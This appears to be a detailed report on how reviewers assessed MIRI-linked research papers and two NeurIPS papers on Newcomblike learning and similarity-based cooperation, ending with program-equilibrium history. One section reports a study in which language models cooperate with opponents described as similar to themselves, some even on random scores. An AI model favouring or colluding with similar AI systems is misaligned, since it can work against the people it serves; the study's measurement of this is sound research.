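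The main criticism was that the authors had not tried the method on any actual self-updating program, and apparently had not built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed, and wrote that Kumar was already leading a follow-on project, but that it was going slowly because HOL itself needed work. He added that MIRI wanted to encourage specialists in program verification to develop tools that could handle systems that change themselves, and did not want to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

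The advisers were less enthusiastic about the paper's relevance to safety. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because future AI systems would probably rely on heuristics rather than on proving theorems. The other rated it "fairly typical".

Before the reviews, Soares had told Open Philanthropy that, if he remembered correctly, the HOL paper left out the AI motivation entirely, which was not quite right. The external reviewer reported that the authors used self-updating software as motivation, and counted the idea as one of the paper's conceptual advances. An adviser found only brief allusions to safety research. The authors seem to have kept the engineering problem and dropped the argument about dangerous AI, leaving a motivation that a verification specialist could recognise and value. This is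 only one reviewer's opinion, though, and Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, so the paper had other advantages.

### Inductive Coherence

A probability distribution over mathematical sentences is coherent if it gives every theorem probability 1 and if the probability that one of two mutually exclusive sentences is true equals the sum of their probabilities. This is too demanding for a reasoner with limited time. If a program will eventually output 7, then "this program outputs 7" is a theorem, and a coherent reasoner must already be certain of it. Earlier researchers, including Abram Demski, a co-author of the paper, had studied algorithms whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. But such an algorithm may give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof, and only then raise it to 1.

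Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a stricter condition. Write M_n(φ) for the probability that the algorithm gives sentence φ at stage n. An inductively coherent algorithm satisfies three requirements:

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If a fast program lists sentences φ_1, φ_2 and so on, each provably implying the next, then M_n(φ_n) settles down to some value.
3. If fast programs list triples of sentences, and for each triple one can prove that exactly one of the three is true (without necessarily being able to prove which), then the three probabilities at stage n tend to a sum of 1.

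"Fast" means running in polynomial time. The proofs may be extremely long, so the algorithm has to recognize the pattern before it finds them. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that such an algorithm exists by modifying Demski's algorithm. They first called the property "uniform coherence", the name the reviewers use.

Both external reviewers struggled to see why the work mattered. One, who worked on decision-making with limited computing power, saw no reason why these were the right properties, and in particular why anyone should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. This reviewer also objected that the algorithm took doubly exponential time, that a decision maker who stopped it early would not know how far its answer was from the final one, and that there was no obvious way to include prior beliefs. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm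 gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods didn't, and pointed out that a search through all proofs takes exponential time.

The first reviewer knew of no earlier work that did quite the same thing, but would have asked for a comparison with E. Mark Gold's research from the 1960s on language identification, in which a learner has to settle eventually on the right rule. The second named proof complexity and the related mathematics of convex relaxations as a relevant field that the paper had not cited. Both complaints were about neighbouring subjects, and neither reviewer claimed that the result was already known.

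Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and supplied one. Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms of induction. Demski's earlier method treated them as independent, so it gave probability zero to their all being true and could not be used to reason about the theory at all. Soares was looking for an ideal that could be approximated later, not a fast, practical algorithm. No program can compute the existing ideals of inductive reasoning, so he took "doubly exponential" to mean mostly "computable", which he considered progress. He did not respond to the suggestions about Gold or proof complexity, but *Logical Induction* (2016), MIRI's fuller result that followed, calls the general problem an old topic and cites work by Good from 1950 and Hacking from 1967.

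The first reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and had a similar reaction. The reviewer wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", and warned that this remark should be taken with a huge grain of salt. Soares replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that didn't suit the established methods of computer science, because some of them might turn out to be easy once somebody looked.

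The motivation problem affected even *Inductive Coherence*, which has almost none of the framing that a hostile referee might object to. It opens with the need to estimate the results of resource-intensive computations, cites work on probabilistic programming, and uses the ordinary vocabulary of logic. An adviser who thought it significantly better written than the average conference submission noticed that the authors never suggested it was about safety. Academic language was not enough to interest reviewers. Omitting their reason for caring about the problem may even have hurt the authors, but the full reason probably would not have helped much. The same adviser had read MIRI's blog post about the work and still did not see how the result would make an AI system safer.

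### Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays

In one example of the prediction problem, a learner watches small computations finish and has to guess the results of larger ones it cannot yet run. Larger computations take longer to finish, so the delay before the learner finds out whether its guess was right grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues treat this as a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner makes predictions one after another and improves as results come in. The learner can consult a collection of forecasters. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the forecaster that did best in hindsight, and the learner is called consistent if its average regret tends to zero.

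The paper's central example shows why this standard goal fails. An environment called P# tosses a fair coin and asks for one prediction about it, tosses another and asks for ten predictions, then a hundred for the next coin, and so on. The learner finds out how a coin landed only after making all the predictions about it. The best possible forecast is always 0.5. But consider two "gamblers", one who always predicts heads with certainty and one who always predicts tails. The loss on each prediction is the squared error, so the cautious forecaster loses 0.25 every time and a gambler loses either 0 or 1. If the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads, the totals are as follows:

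| Forecaster | Total loss after three coins (111 predictions) | Total loss after four coins (1,111 predictions) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 27.75 | 277.75 |
| Always heads | 111 | 111 |
| Always tails | 0 | 1,000 |

Each new coin outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so one of the gamblers is always in the lead when a coin's results come in. The lead is at least 15% of the largest loss anyone could have suffered, and every learner falls this far behind infinitely often, so no learner can be consistent.

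The solution is to compare forecasters only on predictions that were each made after the previous one's result was known. In P#, no coin then counts more than once, so the gamblers' luck averages out. The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares every pair of forecasters this way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if one forecaster in the collection is Bayes-optimal on some subsequence, meaning that it makes the best possible predictions there given what has been observed, then EvOp's loss on that subsequence converges to that forecaster's loss.

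#### Missed and misread work

One external reviewer clearly knew the literature on delayed feedback and listed nine items from it, some of which the paper already cited. They ranged from a 2002 paper by Weinberger and Ordentlich on predicting with a fixed delay, through Mesterharm's work of 2005 and 2007, to a 2016 paper by Khashabi, Quanrud and Taghvaei on strongly convex losses. The reviewer complained that the paper omitted a 2015 paper by Quanrud and Khashabi and wrongly described a 2013 paper by Joulani, György and Szepesvári as assuming bounded delays. According to the reviewer, the 2013 paper's main theorem also covers unbounded delays that grow more slowly than the number of predictions. The reviewed paper now cites Quanrud and Khashabi but still describes the 2013 work as limited to bounded delays.

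The same reviewer thought that the existing framework would have been adequate and that the authors had reinvented it with unclear notation. Soares replied that there were subtle differences that MIRI cared about, but conceded that the notation was more unusual than it had to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield". An adviser also had difficulty with the notation. Reviewers objected to the unfamiliar words and symbols because the field already had its own. These terms did not come from the rationalist community or any other in particular.

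The other external reviewer knew of no other paper on unbounded delays and thought the setup was so new that there was no prior work to build on. The two reviewers disagreed about how much earlier work was relevant, but both thought the paper added little. The better-informed reviewer accepted that both the negative and positive results were new, but considered the negative result trivial, writing that it is enough to delay the nth result by an exponentially long time, so that the learner has seen almost nothing.

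#### Proofs and difficulty

The more serious objections concerned Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends. The proof treats the difference between two forecasters' scores as a kind of random walk, and the reviewer found three gaps in it. First, some quantities depend on the length of the test sequence, which is random and may reveal information about results that the learner has not seen yet. Second, the proof applies a probability bound for fixed numbers to a random one, and the reviewer suggested a remedy for this. Third, the proof does not show that the process is a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the present state. The reviewer concluded that the paper did not establish its results, but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort.

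Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, posted a note to fill the first and third gaps, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares did not discuss the second gap in his reply.

The reviewers differed in how hard they thought the results were to obtain:

| Paper | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|
| HOL paper | About 20 people could start at once; under a year of combined work |
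| Unbounded delays, reviewer with the literature list | An expert could replicate the results in a couple of weeks; a correct write-up might take a month or two |
| Unbounded delays, other external reviewer | A competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two |

The reviewer who gave the shortest estimate thought the main result only required an algorithm that finishes in finite time. This understates the theorem, which is about convergence to the best predictions. Soares called the result less trivial than the first reviewer recognised, but did not dispute that it was fairly easy. He agreed with almost all of the other review, including its judgement that the paper added little.

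#### The standard algorithm

The reviewer with the literature list also asked why the authors had not studied the simplest method, the exponentially weighted average forecaster (EWA). EWA gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses grow, and predicts the weighted average. Soares replied that the authors had designed P# partly to show that EWA fails, and the figures above support him. After the fourth coin, the gambler on heads is ahead of the cautious forecaster by 166.75 points. If a weight falls by a factor of e for every 10 points of loss, the gambler has more than ten million times the weight of the cautious forecaster. EWA will then predict heads with near certainty 10,000 times in a row about a fair coin. Its expected loss is 0.5 on each prediction, twice that of the cautious forecaster.

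The authors also considered the obvious repair, which is to give later predictions less weight so that every coin counts about equally. This works for P#, but fails if the environment repeats the kth coin 10^(10^k) times.

Soares was right about the algorithm, and the reviewer may also have been right about the 2013 theorem. In P#, the wait for a new coin's result is about nine times as long as everything before it, so a guarantee that requires delays to grow more slowly than the number of predictions does not apply. The misunderstanding came partly from the paper's wording. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that a predictor that weights forecasters by their regret will struggle with P#, but they do not call it EWA there, and an expert who knew the method by that name asked for an explanation that was already in the paper.

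The other external reviewer doubted the P# argument itself. The paper defines consistency by expected regret, and the reviewer believed that the cautious forecaster's expected regret does vanish, since neither gambler beats it on average. The reviewer would be right if one averaged each forecaster's loss first and then picked the best forecaster. But the paper's definition picks the best forecaster after the coins have landed and then averages, so the regret stays at 15% or more. Soares did not comment on this objection.

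The first reviewer's broadest complaint was that the authors assumed unlimited computing power to answer a question about limited computing power, which the reviewer called "rather intriguing if not self-defeating". The reviewer also thought that a learner facing several types of computation would need some information about which type came next. Soares admitted that the setup was weird, but replied that the learner was supposed to face all computations at once and find the predictable ones. He added that the learner could see each program's number and when it halted.

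### What Soares predicted, and the IJCAI reviews

Before the reviews, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict how they would turn out. Soares gave these probabilities for a "bad", "meh" or "good" response:

| Paper | External reviewers | Advisers, on progress by MIRI's standards | Advisers, on importance for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20 / 60 / 20 | 15 / 40 / 45 | 45 / 35 / 20 |
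| Unbounded delays | 35 / 57 / 8 | Similar, a little lower | Similar |
| Optimal predictors | 40 / 35 / 25 | Similar | Similar |
| HOL paper | 25 / 65 / 10 | 25 / 25 / 50 | 55 / 30 / 15 |

Nobody asked the reviewers to use these labels, so any scoring of his predictions is approximate. He was broadly right about the two papers on logical uncertainty. He also predicted the criticism that the paper on delays ignored standard simplifications, and explained in advance that most of these would break the link to the problem MIRI cared about. He was wrong about the HOL paper, which got the best external review, an outcome he had given a 10% chance. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer did.

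His forecast for Inductive Coherence contains rare evidence of an ordinary conference review. He expected the reviews to resemble "the IJCAI reviews". He predicted that most reviewers would find the paper fairly well written and the mathematics correct, but would be unsure whether the mathematics was hard, what problem the paper addressed, or what its applications were. He expected a few to complain about missing related work. These are his predictions, not quotations from IJCAI's referees.

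Soares doesn't name the paper that IJCAI reviewed. It is most likely Inductive Coherence, under its earlier title "Uniform Coherence", since he mentions the reviews only in that forecast. His September 2016 reference list still gives it only as a preprint, which fits a rejection, though he doesn't report the decision. Later in the same email he mentions peer reviews that he had forwarded to Open Philanthropy, so copies probably exist. If this was the paper and IJCAI did reject it, then a main-track conference turned down a MIRI paper written in academic language, and the complaints Soares remembered were about difficulty and purpose, not rationalist vocabulary.

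### Whether the papers were a fair sample

MIRI and Open Philanthropy disagreed about what the reviews could show. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano, one of its advisers, might have written with MIRI. Soares had also listed a fifth result, "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which UAI accepted that year. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" external review, far higher than the chance he gave any paper in his table. Open Philanthropy did not review it and doesn't mention it in its account of the selection.

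In an online discussion that autumn, Soares said that Open Philanthropy had turned the paper down because it did not meet other criteria. A colleague at MIRI said it was the only paper they had sent that was written with publication in mind. A critic answered that MIRI should have known its technical quality was in question and sent its best work by academic standards. Soares replied that MIRI had few papers to choose from, having produced only ten on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. He said that if the aim had been to send the most technically impressive work, he would have replaced the two papers on logical uncertainty with the grain of truth paper and Andrew Critch's paper on robust cooperation.

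Soares also objected to judging the two papers on logical uncertainty separately, since he had counted them as a single result. One method respects logical relations between sentences and the other observed frequencies, such as how often each digit appears in π. In his view, the surprise was that the simplest ways of achieving these two goals were incompatible, and neither paper was "particularly compelling on its own". Each external reviewer assessed only one paper, so they could hardly have given credit for the incompatibility. An adviser who had read about it on MIRI's blog found it more interesting than the theorem, but was still not very optimistic.

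His complaint is strongest against using the reviews to measure the best that MIRI could do, because Open Philanthropy left out a paper that a selective conference had accepted and kept two that their own authors did not consider impressive. The complaint is weaker as a defence of the research agenda. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda and talked with MIRI's staff many times, and Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced.

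The sample may be a less misleading guide to how a conference would receive such work than Soares feared. The HOL paper, which had already passed peer review at a specialist conference, got a good external review, and the two preprints did not. Three papers are too few to settle the question, and the HOL reviewer could see that the paper had been published. But the experts seem to have wanted roughly what a programme committee wants: a problem their field recognises, a result that is hard to get, and proofs they can check.

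## Reading the reviews of two NeurIPS papers

Unlike the experts whom Open Philanthropy recruited in 2016, NeurIPS reviewers have to judge whether a paper should be accepted. Two papers on the list of accepted work appeared at NeurIPS, "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" by Bell and colleagues in 2021 and "Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium" by Oesterheld and colleagues in 2023. The reviews of these papers would be the most direct evidence on both framing and novelty.

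Searches for this report did not find the review page of either paper, so the scores, the objections and the authors' replies are missing here. NeurIPS's 2021 reviewer guidelines told reviewers to use OpenReview, a website where conferences can publish reviews, so at least the 2021 reviews may well be public. NeurIPS accepted the 2021 paper as a poster. Bell and colleagues thanked their anonymous reviewers for "exceedingly helpful comments", which suggests that the reviews changed the paper but doesn't show how. The published versions still show which motives and vocabulary the papers used and how well their claims of novelty hold up.

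### Learning when others know the policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each action brings, mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimate after each try. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the reward depends on the situation and the action. Bell and colleagues let the reward also depend on the policy and called the result a Newcomblike decision process.

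Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. Suppose its makers pick one style at random each day and compare the results. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using and treat it the same either way, so careful driving looks better, since it prevents accidents and adds only a little time. If the makers then sell many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and trips take much longer than they did in the experiment. They cite reports that human drivers already bully timid self-driving cars.

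Newcomb's problem is a simple example of this. Suppose the agent's policy one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p but not which action the agent will draw, and fills the opaque box with probability p. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5. The expected payoff is then 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing, so the policy's expected payoff is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

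| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to one-box every time, but a learner that keeps trying both actions cannot settle on it. Whenever it tries two-boxing it gets about 15, so its estimate for two-boxing rises above its estimate for one-boxing and it starts to prefer two-boxing. The learner shifts toward two-boxing at every value of p, because two-boxing always looks better by 5. It can only settle on two-boxing every time, which earns half as much as one-boxing every time.

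Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here, in the paper's terms. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that meets two conditions can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In the long run, it must almost always choose the action with the highest estimated value, and its estimates must become accurate whenever its policy settles. If such a learner settled on a policy that sometimes takes an action worse than some alternative, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would drop the worse action, so it would not have settled.

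Exploration matters because a learner that stopped experimenting early could one-box forever without finding out that two-boxing yields 15. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove the weaker result that the actions still in use must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this trivially.

The theorem covers only learners whose policies settle, and some that never settle do better. Consider an ε-greedy learner, which takes the action with the higher average over all its past rewards, except in a small and shrinking share of rounds, when it tries the other one. Suppose it starts by one-boxing, with an average near 10. When it tries two-boxing, it gets about 15, which may give two-boxing the higher average. The predictor then leaves the box empty, the next rewards are about 5, and the average for two-boxing soon falls below 10 again. This learner would two-box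 only in short bursts and earn almost 10 per round, although its policy would never stop switching. The paper's theorems about how often a learner takes each action do not rule out this outcome.

In other environments, some learners cannot reach a ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner never reaches that policy because it always strongly favours one city. A softmax learner can, because its choice probabilities change smoothly with its estimates, and it favours the city with the higher estimate more strongly only as a "temperature" setting falls.

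Bell and colleagues tested this on a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5, dying in Damascus is worth 0, and surviving is worth 10. If q is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected reward is 10 − 5q in Aleppo and 10q in Damascus, which are equal when q = 2/3. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each cooling speed, and the softmax learner reliably found the two-thirds policy when the temperature fell slowly enough. They also proved that even a slowly cooling softmax learner does not settle in a three-action problem they built. They suspected the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the learner's probabilities, where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, but they could not prove it.

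Game theorists had known similar facts for decades. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. In a symmetric game, a policy played against an opponent who follows the same policy is ratifiable exactly when the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play, a learning method from the 1950s that resembles value-based learning, can converge only to Nash equilibria. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it may not converge at all.

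Bell and colleagues cite this work and explain how theirs differs. Game theory assumes that the other players respond optimally, whereas a Newcomblike environment may respond to the policy in any way, as careless or confused drivers do. The type of result was familiar, so the paper's novelty lies mainly in its more general model and the application of that model to standard learning algorithms.

### Cars at the start, safety at the end

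The introduction discusses self-driving cars and recommendation systems, and does not mention superintelligence or catastrophe. Users of a recommendation system, for example, may avoid clicking on a cat video because they expect to be shown more cat videos. Bell and colleagues say machine learning researchers should care about simple value-based learners in particular because most real situations are only partly Newcomblike, and because these learners are well developed and sometimes converge to good policies anyway.

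In the closing discussion, Bell and colleagues hope that a better understanding of learning agents will help people design and deploy AI safely, and they want learners that can handle Newcomblike dynamics "effectively and safely". Their acknowledgements thank the funders and organisers of the 2018 AI Safety Camp on Gran Canaria, and the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The earlier list of accepted papers marks this one as a borderline case, but the acknowledgements make the safety motive much clearer. The reviewers probably never saw them, because submissions are anonymous.

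The paper's specialist terms come mostly from philosophy. It uses "ratifiable" and "Death in Damascus" but doesn't mention updatelessness, logical counterfactuals or functional decision theory (FDT), and its reference list has no entry for FDT. The title includes "Newcomblike", so naming Newcomb's problem prominently did not prevent acceptance at NeurIPS. The paper doesn't use the forums' own terms, so its acceptance is little evidence of how reviewers would have treated them.

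### Earlier work on learning in Newcomb's problem

Bell and colleagues claim that Newcomblike problems had been "largely absent" from research on reinforcement learning. At least one earlier work had tested reinforcement learners on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bell and colleagues do not cite this work, a four-page abstract from the Technical University of Munich titled *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016).

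Its setting is an oil field on the sea floor, where two wells are leaking and two robots that cannot communicate must each decide whether to repair one. These are the payoffs to one robot:

| | The other repairs | The other does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Do not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since not repairing is better by 1,000 whatever the other robot does. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Meyer and colleagues treat it as a pair of Newcomb's problems. If the other robot makes the same choice with probability p, repairing is worth −2,000p − 4,000(1 − p) and not repairing is worth −3,000p − 1,000(1 − p), so repairing is better when p is above 0.75. They also replace one robot with a human in a small submarine, who loses 1,000,000 if left alone with the leaks. The human should go down only if about 99.9% certain that the robot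 will help.

Meyer and colleagues describe p as the chance that the other robot repairs, but their formula works only if p is the chance that the two choices match. If the other robot's choice were independent, not repairing would be better by 1,000 at any value of p.

They ran two learners for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs. One used Sarsa, and the other averaged the payouts from each action. Both learned to repair when p was high and not when it was low. When p was near 0.75, the Sarsa learner chose more or less at random. In Newcomb's terms, both learned to one-box against an accurate predictor, which seems to contradict Bell and colleagues' theorem.

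The explanation is that the predictors differ. In the oil field, the prediction matches the action with a fixed probability, whatever the learner's policy is, so the reward depends only on the action. With the payoffs of 10 and 5 used above and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing yields an average of 9.9 and two-boxing 5.1, so any competent learner will find that one-boxing is better. In the model of Bell and colleagues, the predictor knows the policy but cannot predict the random draw. A learner that usually one-boxes will therefore usually find the box full when it tries two-boxing, which makes two-boxing look attractive.

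Bell and colleagues write in a footnote that the version with fixed accuracy can be modelled as an ordinary Markov decision process, and that they consider their own version more realistic for AI. A program can act almost at random while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities it uses. The Munich abstract thus covers a case that they had already set aside as standard.

They do credit other predecessors. Max Albert and Ronald Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018) studied learners that assign a value to a whole policy, and usually found that such learners end up with the policy that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. Oesterheld (2019) modelled reinforcement learners as agents that an overseer scores after each choice, but he assumed they had already formed their beliefs and did not model the learning. Albert and Heiner's work was an economics discussion paper, and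 Oesterheld's 2019 article appeared in a philosophy journal.

"Largely absent" is therefore a fair description, at least based on these few works. A well-informed reviewer could have asked Bell and colleagues to cite Meyer and colleagues and to move the footnote's distinction into the main text, but not claimed that the theorems were already known, because the Munich abstract contains simulations and no general results.

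### Cooperation from a single number

Oesterheld and colleagues start from program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code and so can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They list three obstacles to using this with modern AI: agents are rarely fully transparent to each other; full transparency creates a great many equilibria, some of them bad; and a neural network would have to take as input another network at least as large as itself. They instead show each agent one number that measures how different the two agents' policies are.

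In their example, each player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if she herself defects. Each player submits a threshold. Her agent then sees the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 separately for each agent, and cooperates if this number is no higher than her threshold.

If both players submit a threshold of 1, the distance is 0, the noise never exceeds 1, and both agents always cooperate. Suppose Player 1 tries to gain by lowering her threshold while Player 2 stays at 1:

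| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Lowering the threshold also makes the two policies less alike, so Player 2's agent receives a larger number and cooperates less often. Player 1 gains 2 points of defection for every point of cooperation she loses, but each lost point of cooperation lowers her payoff by 3. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help, because it also increases the distance between the policies. Neither player can therefore gain by changing her own threshold, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

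Cooperation is not guaranteed even in this example. If the benefit from the other's cooperation were below 2 instead of 3, a player would gain by lowering their threshold, and cooperation would break down. Both players submitting 0.5, so that each agent cooperates half the time, is also an equilibrium, as is both always defecting.

The general result is a folk theorem, which describes the outcomes that can occur in equilibrium. Any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself against a hostile opponent can be supported in equilibrium by some measure of difference. One number can therefore support every outcome that full transparency can. However, the proof depends on being free to choose the measure, and it uses one that outputs 0 when a player faces the intended partner and 1 when she faces anyone else. That measure can treat two quite different policies as similar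 and two identical ones as different.

Oesterheld and colleagues recognise that this is odd and add a second theorem. It requires a symmetric game in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Among other restrictions, the measure must treat the players alike and must never give a copy a higher difference score than another policy. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for both. The proof relies on the worse-off player being able to copy the other's policy. For example, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 in the game above, the agents cooperate 25% and 50% of the time, and the players get 2.25 and 1.25. If the worse-off player copied the other's threshold of 0.5, both would get 2.

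They then tested whether neural networks could learn such equilibria in a more complicated version of the game, in which cooperating means imitating one mathematical function and defecting means imitating another. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. In 26 runs, each network simply learned its best response to the other in turn. None of these runs ended in cooperation, and the average payoff was −5.257. In 28 further runs, they first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random opponents. The networks ended in partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

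This is good evidence that the equilibria exist and that learning can preserve some cooperation. It is weaker evidence that agents will find these equilibria on their own, since the first stage had already taught the networks to cooperate with copies. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the networks cooperated almost fully after that stage and then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation.

### Where the number comes from

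The 2023 paper suggests that a mediator could supply the similarity number, or that agents might notice that they came from the same code base. It does not show how to measure similarity between real systems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which Conitzer also co-wrote, identifies this as an open question and tries to answer it for language models.

The researchers told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and were always cooperating by the time similarity reached 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of its decisions, and never at 100%.

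The researchers then computed similarity from the models' answers to existing test sets. The choice of test set made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. This makes the 2023 theory hard to apply, because it assumes that the score is credible. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a constant score leaves only the original game's equilibria, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Random noise carries no more information about the other player than a constant does. If a model cooperates because of a meaningless score, an opponent who can defect without affecting the score can exploit it.

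### Principals instead of agents

Oesterheld and colleagues open with trading programs and self-driving cars that meet at a crossing, and say they want better outcomes when machine learning agents interact. They mention that "peaceful outcomes are not a given", but neither the introduction nor the conclusion discusses safety or catastrophe. The safety motive is plainer outside the paper. When Filan (2023) interviewed Oesterheld for a podcast on AI safety, Filan began with governments that use AI to run their militaries and need those systems to avoid pointless conflict. The example was Filan's, but Oesterheld was willing to present his work to an audience with such concerns.

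The paper uses "similarity-based cooperation" instead of the forum term "acausal cooperation". Newcomb's problem appears near the end, under related work, where Oesterheld and colleagues say that their work was inspired by the idea that one should sometimes cooperate with similar opponents. They trace this idea through academic authors such as Steven Brams, Lewis and Hofstadter. In the introduction, they also cite the MIRI paper by Barasz and colleagues without mentioning its origin. They thus acknowledge the forums' research as background but leave out most of the forums' vocabulary.

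The reframing also changes the mathematics. Philosophers ask whether an agent facing its copy should cooperate, and the answer depends on whether the agent follows EDT or causal decision theory (CDT). Oesterheld and colleagues ask which policy a principal, the person who sends the agent, should submit. Her choice of threshold causally affects the number that the other agent sees, so CDT and EDT do not have to disagree. They write that this avoids the philosophical problems, and they credit Gauthier with a similar change of perspective. Reviewers could therefore check the theorems without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

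*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* returns to the agent's point of view. It defines b as the probability that the other agent will make the same change if this agent changes its strategy. With the payoffs above, switching from mutual cooperation to defection gives an expected payoff of 4 − 3b, so cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/3. This is EDT-style reasoning, and the introduction names EDT, CDT and, in a footnote, FDT. It also describes the evidential argument as controversial, an issue the 2023 paper did not need to address.

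### The preprint and the new title

Oesterheld and colleagues posted a preprint titled "Similarity-based Cooperation" in 2022. Its title and main text now match the NeurIPS version. Searches for this report found only the revised text, so it is unknown whether the 2022 version had a different motivation, different theorems or more forum vocabulary.

The change of title alone doesn't suggest that the authors were distancing the paper from the forums, because neither title uses the forums' terms. A game theorist who sees "equilibrium" in the new title knows what kind of result to expect. The old title may also have been too easy to confuse with existing work. The accepted paper cites a 2017 article by Caterina Cruciani, Anna Moretti and Paolo Pellizzari on "similarity-based cooperation" in simulated populations, and psychologists had studied how perceived similarity affects willingness to cooperate.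 A reviewer might have pointed out the overlap, or the authors might have noticed it themselves.

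## Judging novelty against earlier game theory: the case of program equilibrium

The two NeurIPS papers dealt with questions on which earlier work was thin or scattered. Program equilibrium is a harder test of novelty, because game theorists had a definition, a general theorem and several competing models before anyone at MIRI wrote about it. A reviewer who knows that literature has to ask separately whether the setting, the outcome, the program and the method of proof are new, since a paper can contribute a better way of reaching a known outcome.

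### What game theorists already had

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Two players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 1 each.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) lets players submit programs that can read each other's text. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose these programs. Tennenholtz's main example, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it get 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, her opponent's program defects and she gets at most 1.

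Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for any number of players, which says that the possible outcomes are those that leave each player no worse off than if all the others punished her. To reach such an outcome, every player submits the same program text, which lists what each player should do and how the rest should punish anyone whose text differs. In the game above, a punished player can still get 1. Suppose Ann's program cooperates 60% of the time and Bob's always does. Ann gets 2.4 on average and Bob gets 1.2, which he accepts because he would get at most 1 if he changed his program.

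The exact-copy program is older than this theorem. The economist Preston McAfee wrote about it in 1984, J. V. Howard in the journal Theory and Decision in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein in a 1998 book on bounded rationality. In episode *49* of Filan's podcast (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld thought that people had reinvented the setting about three times, and said that all the early papers arrived at the same program. Tennenholtz mentions Howard only in passing, as someone who had discussed conditional moves, but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

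Games and Economic Behavior published Tennenholtz's paper although its best-known program had been in print since at least 1988. Tennenholtz added a general theorem and a precise programming language without loops, so that every program halts. If reviewers applied the same standard to later papers, a new theorem within the old setting would be novel enough.

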